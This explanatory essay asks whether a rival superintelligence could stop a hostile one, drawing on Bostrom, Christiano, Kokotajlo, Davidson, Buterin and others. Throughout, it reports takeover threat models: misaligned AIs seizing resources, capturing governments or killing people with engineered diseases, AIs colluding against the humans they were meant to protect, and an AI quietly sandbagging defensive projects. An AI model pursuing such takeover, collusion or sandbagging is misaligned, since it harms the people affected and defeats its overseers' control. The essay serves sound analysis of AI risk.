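# Could a superintelligence be stopped by a rival superintelligence, human-made or alien?

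## What would it mean for one superintelligence to stop another?

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems acting together, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. If one tried to take control of the Earth, and then of as much of the universe as it could reach, another might stop it. A second laboratory or state on Earth could build this rival months or years after the first superintelligence appears. Or aliens could have built it near a distant star, and the two might meet perhaps a billion years from now, which is roughly the wait in the economist Robin Hanson's model of fast-expanding "grabby" civilisations.

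Rivals on Earth would run on similar chips, draw on much the same research and act among the same people, whose survival could depend on the outcome. By the time a superintelligence from Earth met an alien one in deep space, events on Earth would long since have decided humanity's fate, and the two would be competing for galaxies.

### Whose values, and how much power

A superintelligence is aligned to its creators if it pursues what the people, or the aliens, who built it want. A misaligned one pursues something else. Writers on the subject often refer only to what humans want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), for example, describes the alignment problem as making sure that "artificial agents want what we want them to want". The "we" matters little with one AI and one humanity, but with rivals it leaves unclear whose wants count. A superintelligence perfectly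 aligned to one government could conquer everybody else, and an alien one could serve its makers faithfully while caring nothing for humans. Misalignment also comes in degrees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned because its goal is undesirable but threatens nobody.

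*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a superintelligence that stayed out of sight and enforced a few background rules. Under this definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if an alien civilisation were within reach, but many singletons could coexist in a universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar world, in which none of several powers can dominate the rest.

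A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take full control whatever the others do. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have given its holder control of the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. By the same reasoning, a lead that is decisive against human armies may not be decisive against a second superintelligence.

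Having such an advantage is also different from using it. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion thread for readers of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader suggested that a quick attack on Soviet cities could have led to American domination of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The United States never launched such an attack. Slate Star Codex's blog essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) remarks that the Americans mostly failed to press their advantage. Other countries built their own bombs.

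### Why it would expand

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) lists five such intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping its final goals from changing, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

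A superintelligence that wants resources has reason to expand into space once it can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself. It needs only one successful launch, because the probe's copies can continue the expansion, so even a small benefit justifies the effort. Bostrom imagines an agent that cares only about its home planet. It could still use distant matter to build computers that plan for the planet and defences that guard it. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that it had made 32. The likely result is a sphere of machinery that grows at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of space carries the remaining galaxies out of reach.

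Bostrom limited this picture to a superintelligence without serious rivals, in a region where no other intelligent life has settled. He wrote that where other superintelligences might exist, strategic considerations complicate matters "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

Thorstad makes the main objection to instrumental convergence, which is that an agent that would find power useful will not necessarily do whatever it takes to get it, just as a person with many uses for money will not necessarily rob a bank.

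Tarsney's paper helps show how widely the prediction applies. It models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events, always picking the option with the best expected outcome. The agent has more power when it could bring about a wider range of prospects, where a prospect assigns probabilities to final outcomes. If nothing is known about the agent's goals, it is at least as likely to choose more power as less, under several precise definitions of "more". But many situations cannot be ranked by power. One may offer better protection against a few bad outcomes, which suits an agent content with most outcomes, while another may make a few good outcomes more likely, which suits an agent that likes only those few.

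The instrumental convergence argument is strongest when an agent could gain near-absolute power. An agent able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty can get what it wants, whatever that is, so most agents will find such power tempting unless they would have to give up a great deal for it or can expect to do very well without it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting how agents will behave in a multipolar world, where none can hope for such power. A strong enough rival could therefore change how a superintelligence behaves before any fight, by putting near-absolute power out of its reach.

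### Why it might not share anyone's values

Greater intelligence need not bring better or shared values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superhuman system could use that skill to calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if objective moral facts exist, because an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

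Evolved aliens may have motives less strange to us than those of machines. They would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and if they were social, perhaps about loyalty and reputation too. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. So an alien superintelligence that remained aligned with its makers might want things that humans could at least recognise, whereas one that had escaped their control might have goals as foreign to its makers as to us.

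*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* raises the main objection, that Bostrom's arguments show a superintelligence with hostile goals is possible, but not that one is likely. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. It is less reassuring as more projects try to build a superintelligence, because a small chance of disaster in each can add up to a large chance of disaster in at least one. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) instead criticize the wider argument for existential risk. They argue that predictions of superintelligence rely on a notion of general intelligence, while orthogonality relies on a narrower, instrumental one, so the two cannot both be premises in a single argument for that risk.

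### Five senses of "stopped"

A superintelligence bent on expansion could fail in several ways, and they leave very different worlds behind.

- **Prevented.** Someone keeps it from arising at all. The leader is best placed to do this: Bostrom notes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep others from catching up.
- **Defeated.** It arises, a rival attacks or resists it, and it loses its power for good.
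- **Confined.** It keeps what it holds but cannot pass a border. In one of Bostrom's cases, an agent that starts late finds that competitors have already secured every resource within reach.
- **Bought off.** It accepts a share and leaves the rest alone. Bostrom suggests how such a bargain might hold: each party could rewrite its own goals so that it values keeping its promises for their own sake, and let the other verify the change.
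- **Deterred.** It is able to make the attempt and does not, because it expects to lose more than it would gain.

Tarsney's two exceptions to the claim that near-absolute power is attractive correspond to the last two items. An agent that can expect to do very well without seizing power can be bargained with, and an agent that would face severe consequences for trying can be deterred. Neither approach requires destroying the agent, but deterrence lasts only while the consequences stay severe. A hostile leader can use prevention as readily as a benign one can, and the system it keeps from being built might have protected people.

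Arguments for one of these outcomes often fail to support another. Suppose that aliens settled every galaxy beyond a certain distance from the Milky Way long ago, and that defending a galaxy takes far fewer resources than attacking one. A misaligned superintelligence from Earth would then be confined, and most of the universe would be safe from it. But it would reach the aliens' border only after it had taken the Earth and spread through the galaxies in between, so the aliens would not have saved any humans.

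### One winner, or many watchers

In his note on singletons, which grew out of informal remarks from 2002, Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He pointed to the long rise in the scale of human organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international bodies, and to the chance that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology would give one agency a decisive lead. He also saw the danger that if a singleton goes bad, there will be no other states to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, as there are when a single state goes bad.

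Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applied this reasoning to AI at length. The idea has since become a strategic outlook, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". It holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise every opponent easily. The paper cites statements by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, among others. The doctrine assumes that the builders stay in control of what they have built. People who expect them to lose control may still expect a single winner, though not a human one.

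Others hope that many AIs together could stop a dangerous one. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in a 2007 talk at Stanford, which a commenter on KatjaGrace's thread transcribed. He said that humans will probably be unable to monitor minds so much faster than their own, "but AIs could monitor AIs". They would do so within a large population of AIs and humans who all follow a common constitution and have an interest in stopping anyone who breaks it. Sam Altman made a similar argument to the journalist Steven Levy when he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in 2015. Altman said that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor.

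The science-fiction writer David Brin has argued for a legal and institutional form of the idea. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, proposes AIs that are individually accountable, and rejects three common pictures of AI: a corporate slave, an ever-spreading blob and one all-embracing "Skynet". Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, takes markets, courts, science and democracy as proof that regulated competition can restrain the powerful. He also suggests that intelligent machines might infer from the apparent emptiness of the cosmos that most alien civilisations fell under monopolies of power and stagnated, and might choose to preserve competition for that reason.

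The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity may be safer with many superintelligences than with one. Suppose each new superintelligence has a ten per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If only one wins, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a good outcome, but if a large number survive side by side, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and even a minority can matter in a coalition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein grant that people could still die as bystanders in a long war between machines. Their argument also assumes that the chances are independent. If every laboratory trains its systems in much the same way, the systems may all share the same flaw, and having many of them would then be hardly safer than having one.

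OpenAI's founders hoped that many AIs would keep a dangerous one in check. Slate Star Codex replied that this hope makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can control it. If one system leaps ahead in weeks, the AIs meant to check it will not exist in time to help, and publishing the designs for everyone's benefit lets the least careful builder determine how fast AI develops.

### What the arguments assume

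Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how large the lead is, how well the parties can coordinate, and how far their values differ.

According to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first system ends up without a rival if its lead gives it time to prepare an attack before a second system has both caught up and prepared a defence. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases the opposing view that progress will be gradual and widely shared, so the leader's rivals will be only slightly behind and can form coalitions against it.

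AIs would need to coordinate to form a coalition against an aggressor, but AIs that can make reliable agreements could also make a deal with the aggressor at the expense of the humans they were supposed to protect. Although Brin is optimistic, he concedes that AIs may find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely.

Two superintelligences that wanted the same things would have little reason to stop each other. Bostrom counts universal agreement on values as one way a singleton could form, and *Against Coercion* (2026) describes how such agreement might arise: if moral truths hold independently of human, extraterrestrial or AI nature, an AI could discover and adopt them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the clean separation of intelligence from values for a different reason: what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to flourish. That gives some reason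 to expect common ground among evolved species, though their needs may differ, but the argument applies less to machines that never had to survive in the wild.

Conflict requires different values and an unwillingness to give way. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. All of them therefore have absolute power over the pizza at once. If their tastes differed and they were not deferential, each could be sure of getting their choice only if the others were unable to object.

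## Would the first superintelligence be too far ahead to be stopped?

A rival can stop a superintelligence only if the rival exists in time and is strong enough. People who expect the first superintelligence to win outright doubt that any rival would meet both conditions, because AI can do AI research. Each system helps to design the next one sooner, so a project that starts a few months early may have vastly more capable AI by the time anyone else starts. Writers call this feedback an intelligence explosion, and the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff.

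### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. The effort grows slowly while humans do the research, but once the system does most of it, the effort grows with the system's intelligence. The pace then depends on how the difficulty changes. If improvement becomes twice as hard each time intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If improvement becomes easier, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

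Bostrom then compared the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects, which in past technological races was a few months to a few years. The first project would finish a takeoff lasting days before the second had begun its own, but several projects would have time to go through a takeoff lasting decades side by side. The argument about fast takeoffs is also part of the "dominance doctrine". Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

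Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could go from an unremarkable system to an unstoppable one in weeks or even hours. Much of his evidence came from biology. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet humans have been to the Moon. He inferred that a few insights into how to think could make a system far more capable, and that a system able to rewrite its own design might find them quickly.

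Hanson argued instead from economic history. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, but neither left one small group with everything, because innovations leaked and their owners gained by trading. He expected a capable AI to need many separate parts and a lot of knowledge, which many firms would develop and sell to one another. He thought a single team would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, and he saw no reason to expect that.

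### What a lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path of exponential growth, with capability doubling every D months, and the second is L months behind. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower, and this ratio stays constant for as long as the doubling time does. A six-month lag gives a ratio of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month.

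One measure of capability is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The last column below gives the factor for a follower that has cut its lag to one month, perhaps by theft.

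| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage, six-month lag | Leader's advantage, one-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| 7 months (METR's older estimate) | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 3.6 months (newer pace) | 3.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

These factors only roughly indicate how much a given lag matters, because a system that can do jobs three times as long may not be three times as hard to beat in a conflict.

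With faster-than-exponential growth, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises over time. In the simplest model, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. A follower on the same path, L months behind, has capability proportional to 1/(T − t + L), so the ratio is 1 + L/(T − t). With a constant six-month lag, the ratio is 1.5 a year before T, 7 a month before and 61 three days before.

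No real system can grow without limit, so chips, energy or physics will eventually slow the leader down. A follower that is still free to work will then close most of the gap within about six months. The leader's very large advantage is therefore temporary, unless it uses that advantage to prevent others from catching up.

### Can a gradual takeoff still produce a winner?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, revived the gradualist side of the argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse version first. An AI just short of superintelligence would already transform the economy and give its owners military capabilities almost as great as a superintelligence would. The first superintelligence would then arrive in a world full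 of near-superintelligences.

Even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, is fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his definition as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Tom Davidson, who modelled a continuous takeoff in detail, also found it alarmingly quick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, AI in his model goes from doing a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

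Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, granted Christiano's premise of a gradual takeoff but argued in a 2019 piece for AI Impacts that one project could still win. He rated countries on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a 400-point advantage means winning about nine times in ten. Several times in the past 300 years, he claimed, the strongest country would have had that advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier. New ships and aircraft regularly made older ones almost useless. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to those thirty years. Leads of that size are common in technology. Kokotajlo concluded that even a gradual takeoff had at least a 30 per cent chance of giving one project the ability to take over.

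His description of how this might happen contains a mistake. He compares the leader's six-month lead to 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. Only the upper part of that range reaches the thirty years his argument requires.

Kokotajlo found a larger mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he says he confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his model, projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard them, and the more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. A leader that hoards will accumulate more and more ideas that its rivals lack. But a lead of 100 ideas puts it a year ahead when the world finds 100 ideas a year, and only about five weeks ahead when the world finds 1,000 a year.

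He imagines two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind pushes both cars and supplies nine tenths of the leader's acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind represents public research, so the more a leader depends on discoveries everyone can use, the faster its lead in time disappears as progress speeds up.

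This correction nearly reversed his main argument for a widely distributed takeoff, but it left open the case where research is concentrated. Kokotajlo guessed that a single company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

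### Copying, stealing and buying

A follower could steal the leader's models instead of repeating its work. If it can steal each new model a month after the leader trains it, it stays about a month behind however slow its own researchers are, and the last column of the table applies. But a project's capability depends on more than software. A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips can run only about a fifth as many copies of the stolen model, and it will fall behind again if the thefts stop.

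Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would, since the people and institutions involved would stay as slow as they are now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* goes further, arguing that once AIs do all the research, no human will need to know the important secrets, and a data centre full of AIs will have no place for a human spy. But before then, people would still know how to train such a system. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

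Such a theft might not create a useful rival, since a stolen copy of a misaligned model is likely to be misaligned in the same way. If a follower copies only the method and trains its own model, that model is somewhat more likely to have different goals.

### Outgrowing the world without a war

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson also considers whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant without conquest or theft, simply by growing until everyone else is economically irrelevant. He calls his conclusions tentative, and he leaves aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

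Countries' output has recently doubled about every thirty years. Under steady exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size. Davidson expects this to change when AI and robots can do all the work, because output can then buy more workers, who produce more output. Most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly, as he acknowledges. His model uses the same faster-than-exponential curve as before, except that all countries start on the same day and differ in size:

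Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace of growth. If two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, the smaller will have reached only about 109 by the time the larger has grown twentyfold, to 1,200. The larger bloc's share of their combined output will have risen from 60 to 92 per cent.

A country's starting share of world output matters because of trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country entered this kind of growth at once, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or trading bloc has to begin with more than half of world output, as the United States and its allies together already do. Davidson thinks a country leading in AI might reach that share by itself. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise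 would put the United States at about 70 per cent.

No country is self-sufficient, but Davidson does not think this would protect the leader's rivals. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to recreate the work of companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Even if output temporarily fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, each country's share would stay the same, and an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover.

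Davidson takes the spread of technology much more seriously. American companies would have plenty of artificial researchers but would need factories, materials and human hands, most of which are abroad. Their AIs would, for example, tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales. Even an announcement can help followers. Davidson notes that when OpenAI presented its o1 reasoning model, a single graph showing how performance rose with computing time made similar systems much easier to build. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks a US-led bloc might make that effort against authoritarian countries, or a small group might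 after seizing power in a coup.

Several of these obstacles are political and would weaken if a superintelligence ran the leading economy. Competing firms would no longer undermine its export bans, and voters who dislike impoverishing friendly democracies might have no say. But at least at first, the superintelligence would still need goods that only other countries could make.

### How large are the leads now?

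In public rankings the leading laboratories have been close together. In November 2025 xAI's Grok 4.1 held the record on the LMArena leaderboard for less than a day before Google's Gemini 3 beat it by 1,501 points to 1,483 (Zero Shot Press, *The November Revolution*, 2026). LMArena asks people which of two models' answers they prefer and ranks the models on an Elo-type scale, on which an 18-point gap means that people prefer the leader's answer about 53 per cent of the time. Commercial positions change quickly too. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates a company with a third of its rival's revenue would catch up in about a year.

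The rankings leave out unreleased models, and in late 2026 the leading laboratories had stronger models in house than any they had released. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the best closed models. A country or company that relies on open models is therefore further behind the frontier than the rankings suggest.

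METR has come closest to measuring how much a developer's internal models help it. After its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of capabilities, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The speed-up was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. This difference does not establish that Anthropic is pulling away, because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

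Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo assumed in his model that leading companies would hoard their ideas in this way.

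If AI doubles the overall rate of progress, it must speed up researchers' work by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates this larger effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on computing power as well as methods, so doubling its growth through better methods alone requires methods to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour speed-up must be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra guesses that the present labour speed-up is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Such reports deserve some caution. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample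 and the framing of its questions.

METR's estimate led several forecasters to change their minds. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7 times, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Christiano has also become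 much more alarmed, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take much longer. If he is right, a company six months behind today has years to catch up before the lead could become decisive.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, six months now bring as much progress as a year did before. That makes a lead more valuable, but by far less than the factor of 64 that six months of monthly doubling would give. Today's gaps would become decisive only if AI's contribution kept compounding and the leader kept the benefits to itself.

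### From capability to power

A new superintelligence would start with whatever weapons, factories and territory its owners already had. Davidson's appendix on whether a single company could outgrow the world shows how much it might have to add. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. If its machines can double their number every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world combined. Davidson estimates that doubling would at first take about a year, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion. He later added that the better starting point is the stronger AI that would exist just after an explosion in software, which makes fast enough doubling more plausible.

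Military technology has similar delays. Sceptics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) point out that even brilliant designs have to go through procurement and production. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even if a superintelligence directed them. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that humans can settle the question in advance, and compare trying to do so to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them.

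These delays give a follower time. If the leader needs a year to build a decisive force and the follower is six months behind, the follower will have its own superintelligence halfway through the build-up. It may also act before then. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that China might consider striking American data centres if it expected to finish three months behind. A leader that could win with cyberattacks or engineered diseases would not have to wait as long, because these need far fewer factories than fleets of drones.

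A leader might also take over an existing state. When Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the world, he pictures it capturing the American government, rather than fighting it, through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, all enhanced by its technology. He usually imagines that AIs the company built or bought have already taken control of it. A superintelligence that succeeded would have an army, a nuclear arsenal and the largest economy in the world without having to build them itself.

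## Could a defending AI, or the state behind it, stop one that has turned hostile?

A rival that arrives in time still has to side with humanity and win. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, expects it to do both. In January 2024 he told TIME that if someone builds a bad AI, by accident or on purpose, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", just as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He wanted companies to release their models openly, so that society would advance quickly and "the bad guys always trail behind".

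LeCun's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere. But American police can still outgun nearly everyone they meet, and he did not explain what would give good AIs the same advantage over bad ones. His argument depends more on gradual progress. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances step by step in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If progress is gradual, other AIs will at least be nearly as capable as a bad one, though they may share its faults.

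In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, David Brin proposes a way for AIs to police one another. Every powerful AI would keep a "soul kernel", a proof of identity stored in a specific piece of hardware, even if most of its computing happened elsewhere. People and other AIs would refuse to do business with any AI that could not prove who it was. An AI that exposed another's wrongdoing would earn memory, processing power or physical resources. Brin admits that he does not know whether this would work.

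A boycott hurts only an AI that still needs trading partners, so it would do little against one with its own factories. The rewards would also undermine the "relatively equal competitive strength" that Brin wants among AIs, because the best informers would collect the most computing power and pull ahead of the rest.

### Buterin's case for defence

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the bad ending of the AI 2027 scenario. In that ending, a misaligned AI system called Consensus-1 covers the plains with factories and then kills nearly everyone with a dozen engineered diseases in mid-2030. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thinks it unreasonable to assume that the attacker has such technology while everyone else's defences stay as they are today. He argues that if the strongest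 AI can turn fields into solar farms by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors into buildings.

A defence need not work perfectly to deter an attack. Consensus-1 already holds a powerful position before it attacks, and Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure might persuade it not to risk that position.

He sets three preconditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and people must still want to defend themselves. To protect people from an extremely persuasive AI, he suggests giving them their own AIs, which would run on their devices and warn them about manipulation. If time is short, he would start with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

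Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied to Vitalik Buterin in a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He points out that in the bad ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the assistant on a politician's phone would be no more trustworthy than Consensus-1. A misaligned AI could also run many impressive defence projects for its owners while neglecting the few that would stop it.

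In the same discussion, Tom Davidson proposed that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to. Kokotajlo doubts this would settle much, because employees would disagree about whether an omission was sinister or just a difference in judgement.

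Even an aligned defender could come too late. Kokotajlo fears that it would lose if it were six months behind during an intelligence explosion. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI safe to delay a company by more than three months, a delay researchers call the alignment tax. Davidson replied that a hostile AI may need years to build its factories and robots, so a six-month delay seems tolerable.

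A good AI can stop a bad one, then, only if somebody has aligned the defender without falling too far behind, the defender has comparable resources, and defence does not require vastly more resources than attack.

### The polarity problem

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose argument that several superintelligences may be safer than one came up earlier, also modelled how many there are likely to be. They call this the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the first AI attacks as soon as it can and the second prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

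A < L + D

Here A is the time the first AI needs to prepare its attack, L is how much later the second AI starts, and D is the time the second needs to prepare its defence. The time each AI takes to develop appears on both sides and cancels out.

Suppose an attack takes ten weeks to prepare, a defence takes four, and the second AI is eight weeks behind. Its defence will be ready in week 12, two weeks too late, even though defending takes less than half as long as attacking. If the second AI were five weeks behind, its defence would be ready in week nine and it would survive.

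The result therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months and preparation times of days, and whose estimates imply at least a 92 per cent chance that a single AI wins. In another of their examples, an attack takes on average twice as long as the lag and ten times as long as a defence, and the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

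In the model, the first AI then decides whether to attack by comparing its likely gains with what it would lose by failing. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 20 and a failed attack at 10. It will attack if it thinks it has more than an 11 per cent chance of winning. If retaliation would lower the value of failure to minus 100, it needs more than a 60 per cent chance. Extra rivals also discourage it, because it has to beat all of them. If it has an 80 per cent chance against each of five rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of beating all five is 33 per cent. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has further reason to defend itself first.

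All this concerns the survival of AIs, not of people. A second AI might protect itself by hiding copies on distant servers, which humans cannot do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say their model suits conflicts between AIs better than a conflict between an AI and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war. The model also assumes that a finished defence works against every attacker and that the AIs will not bargain. It gives every AI the same development time, so any extra time needed for alignment (the "alignment tax") would have to be added to an aligned defender's lag.

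With more projects, the gaps between them are shorter, so several superintelligences are more likely to survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that more projects also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems at all.

### When AIs fail together

Having several AIs helps most if their chances of being aligned are independent. Suppose there are three AIs, each with an even chance of being misaligned. The chance that all three are misaligned is then one in eight, so there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one is aligned, and the same chance that at least one is misaligned. If shared methods make the three either all aligned or all misaligned, both chances fall to 50 per cent.

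| Result | Independent chances | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All three aligned | 12.5% | 50% |
| Some aligned, some misaligned | 75% | 0% |
| All three misaligned | 12.5% | 50% |

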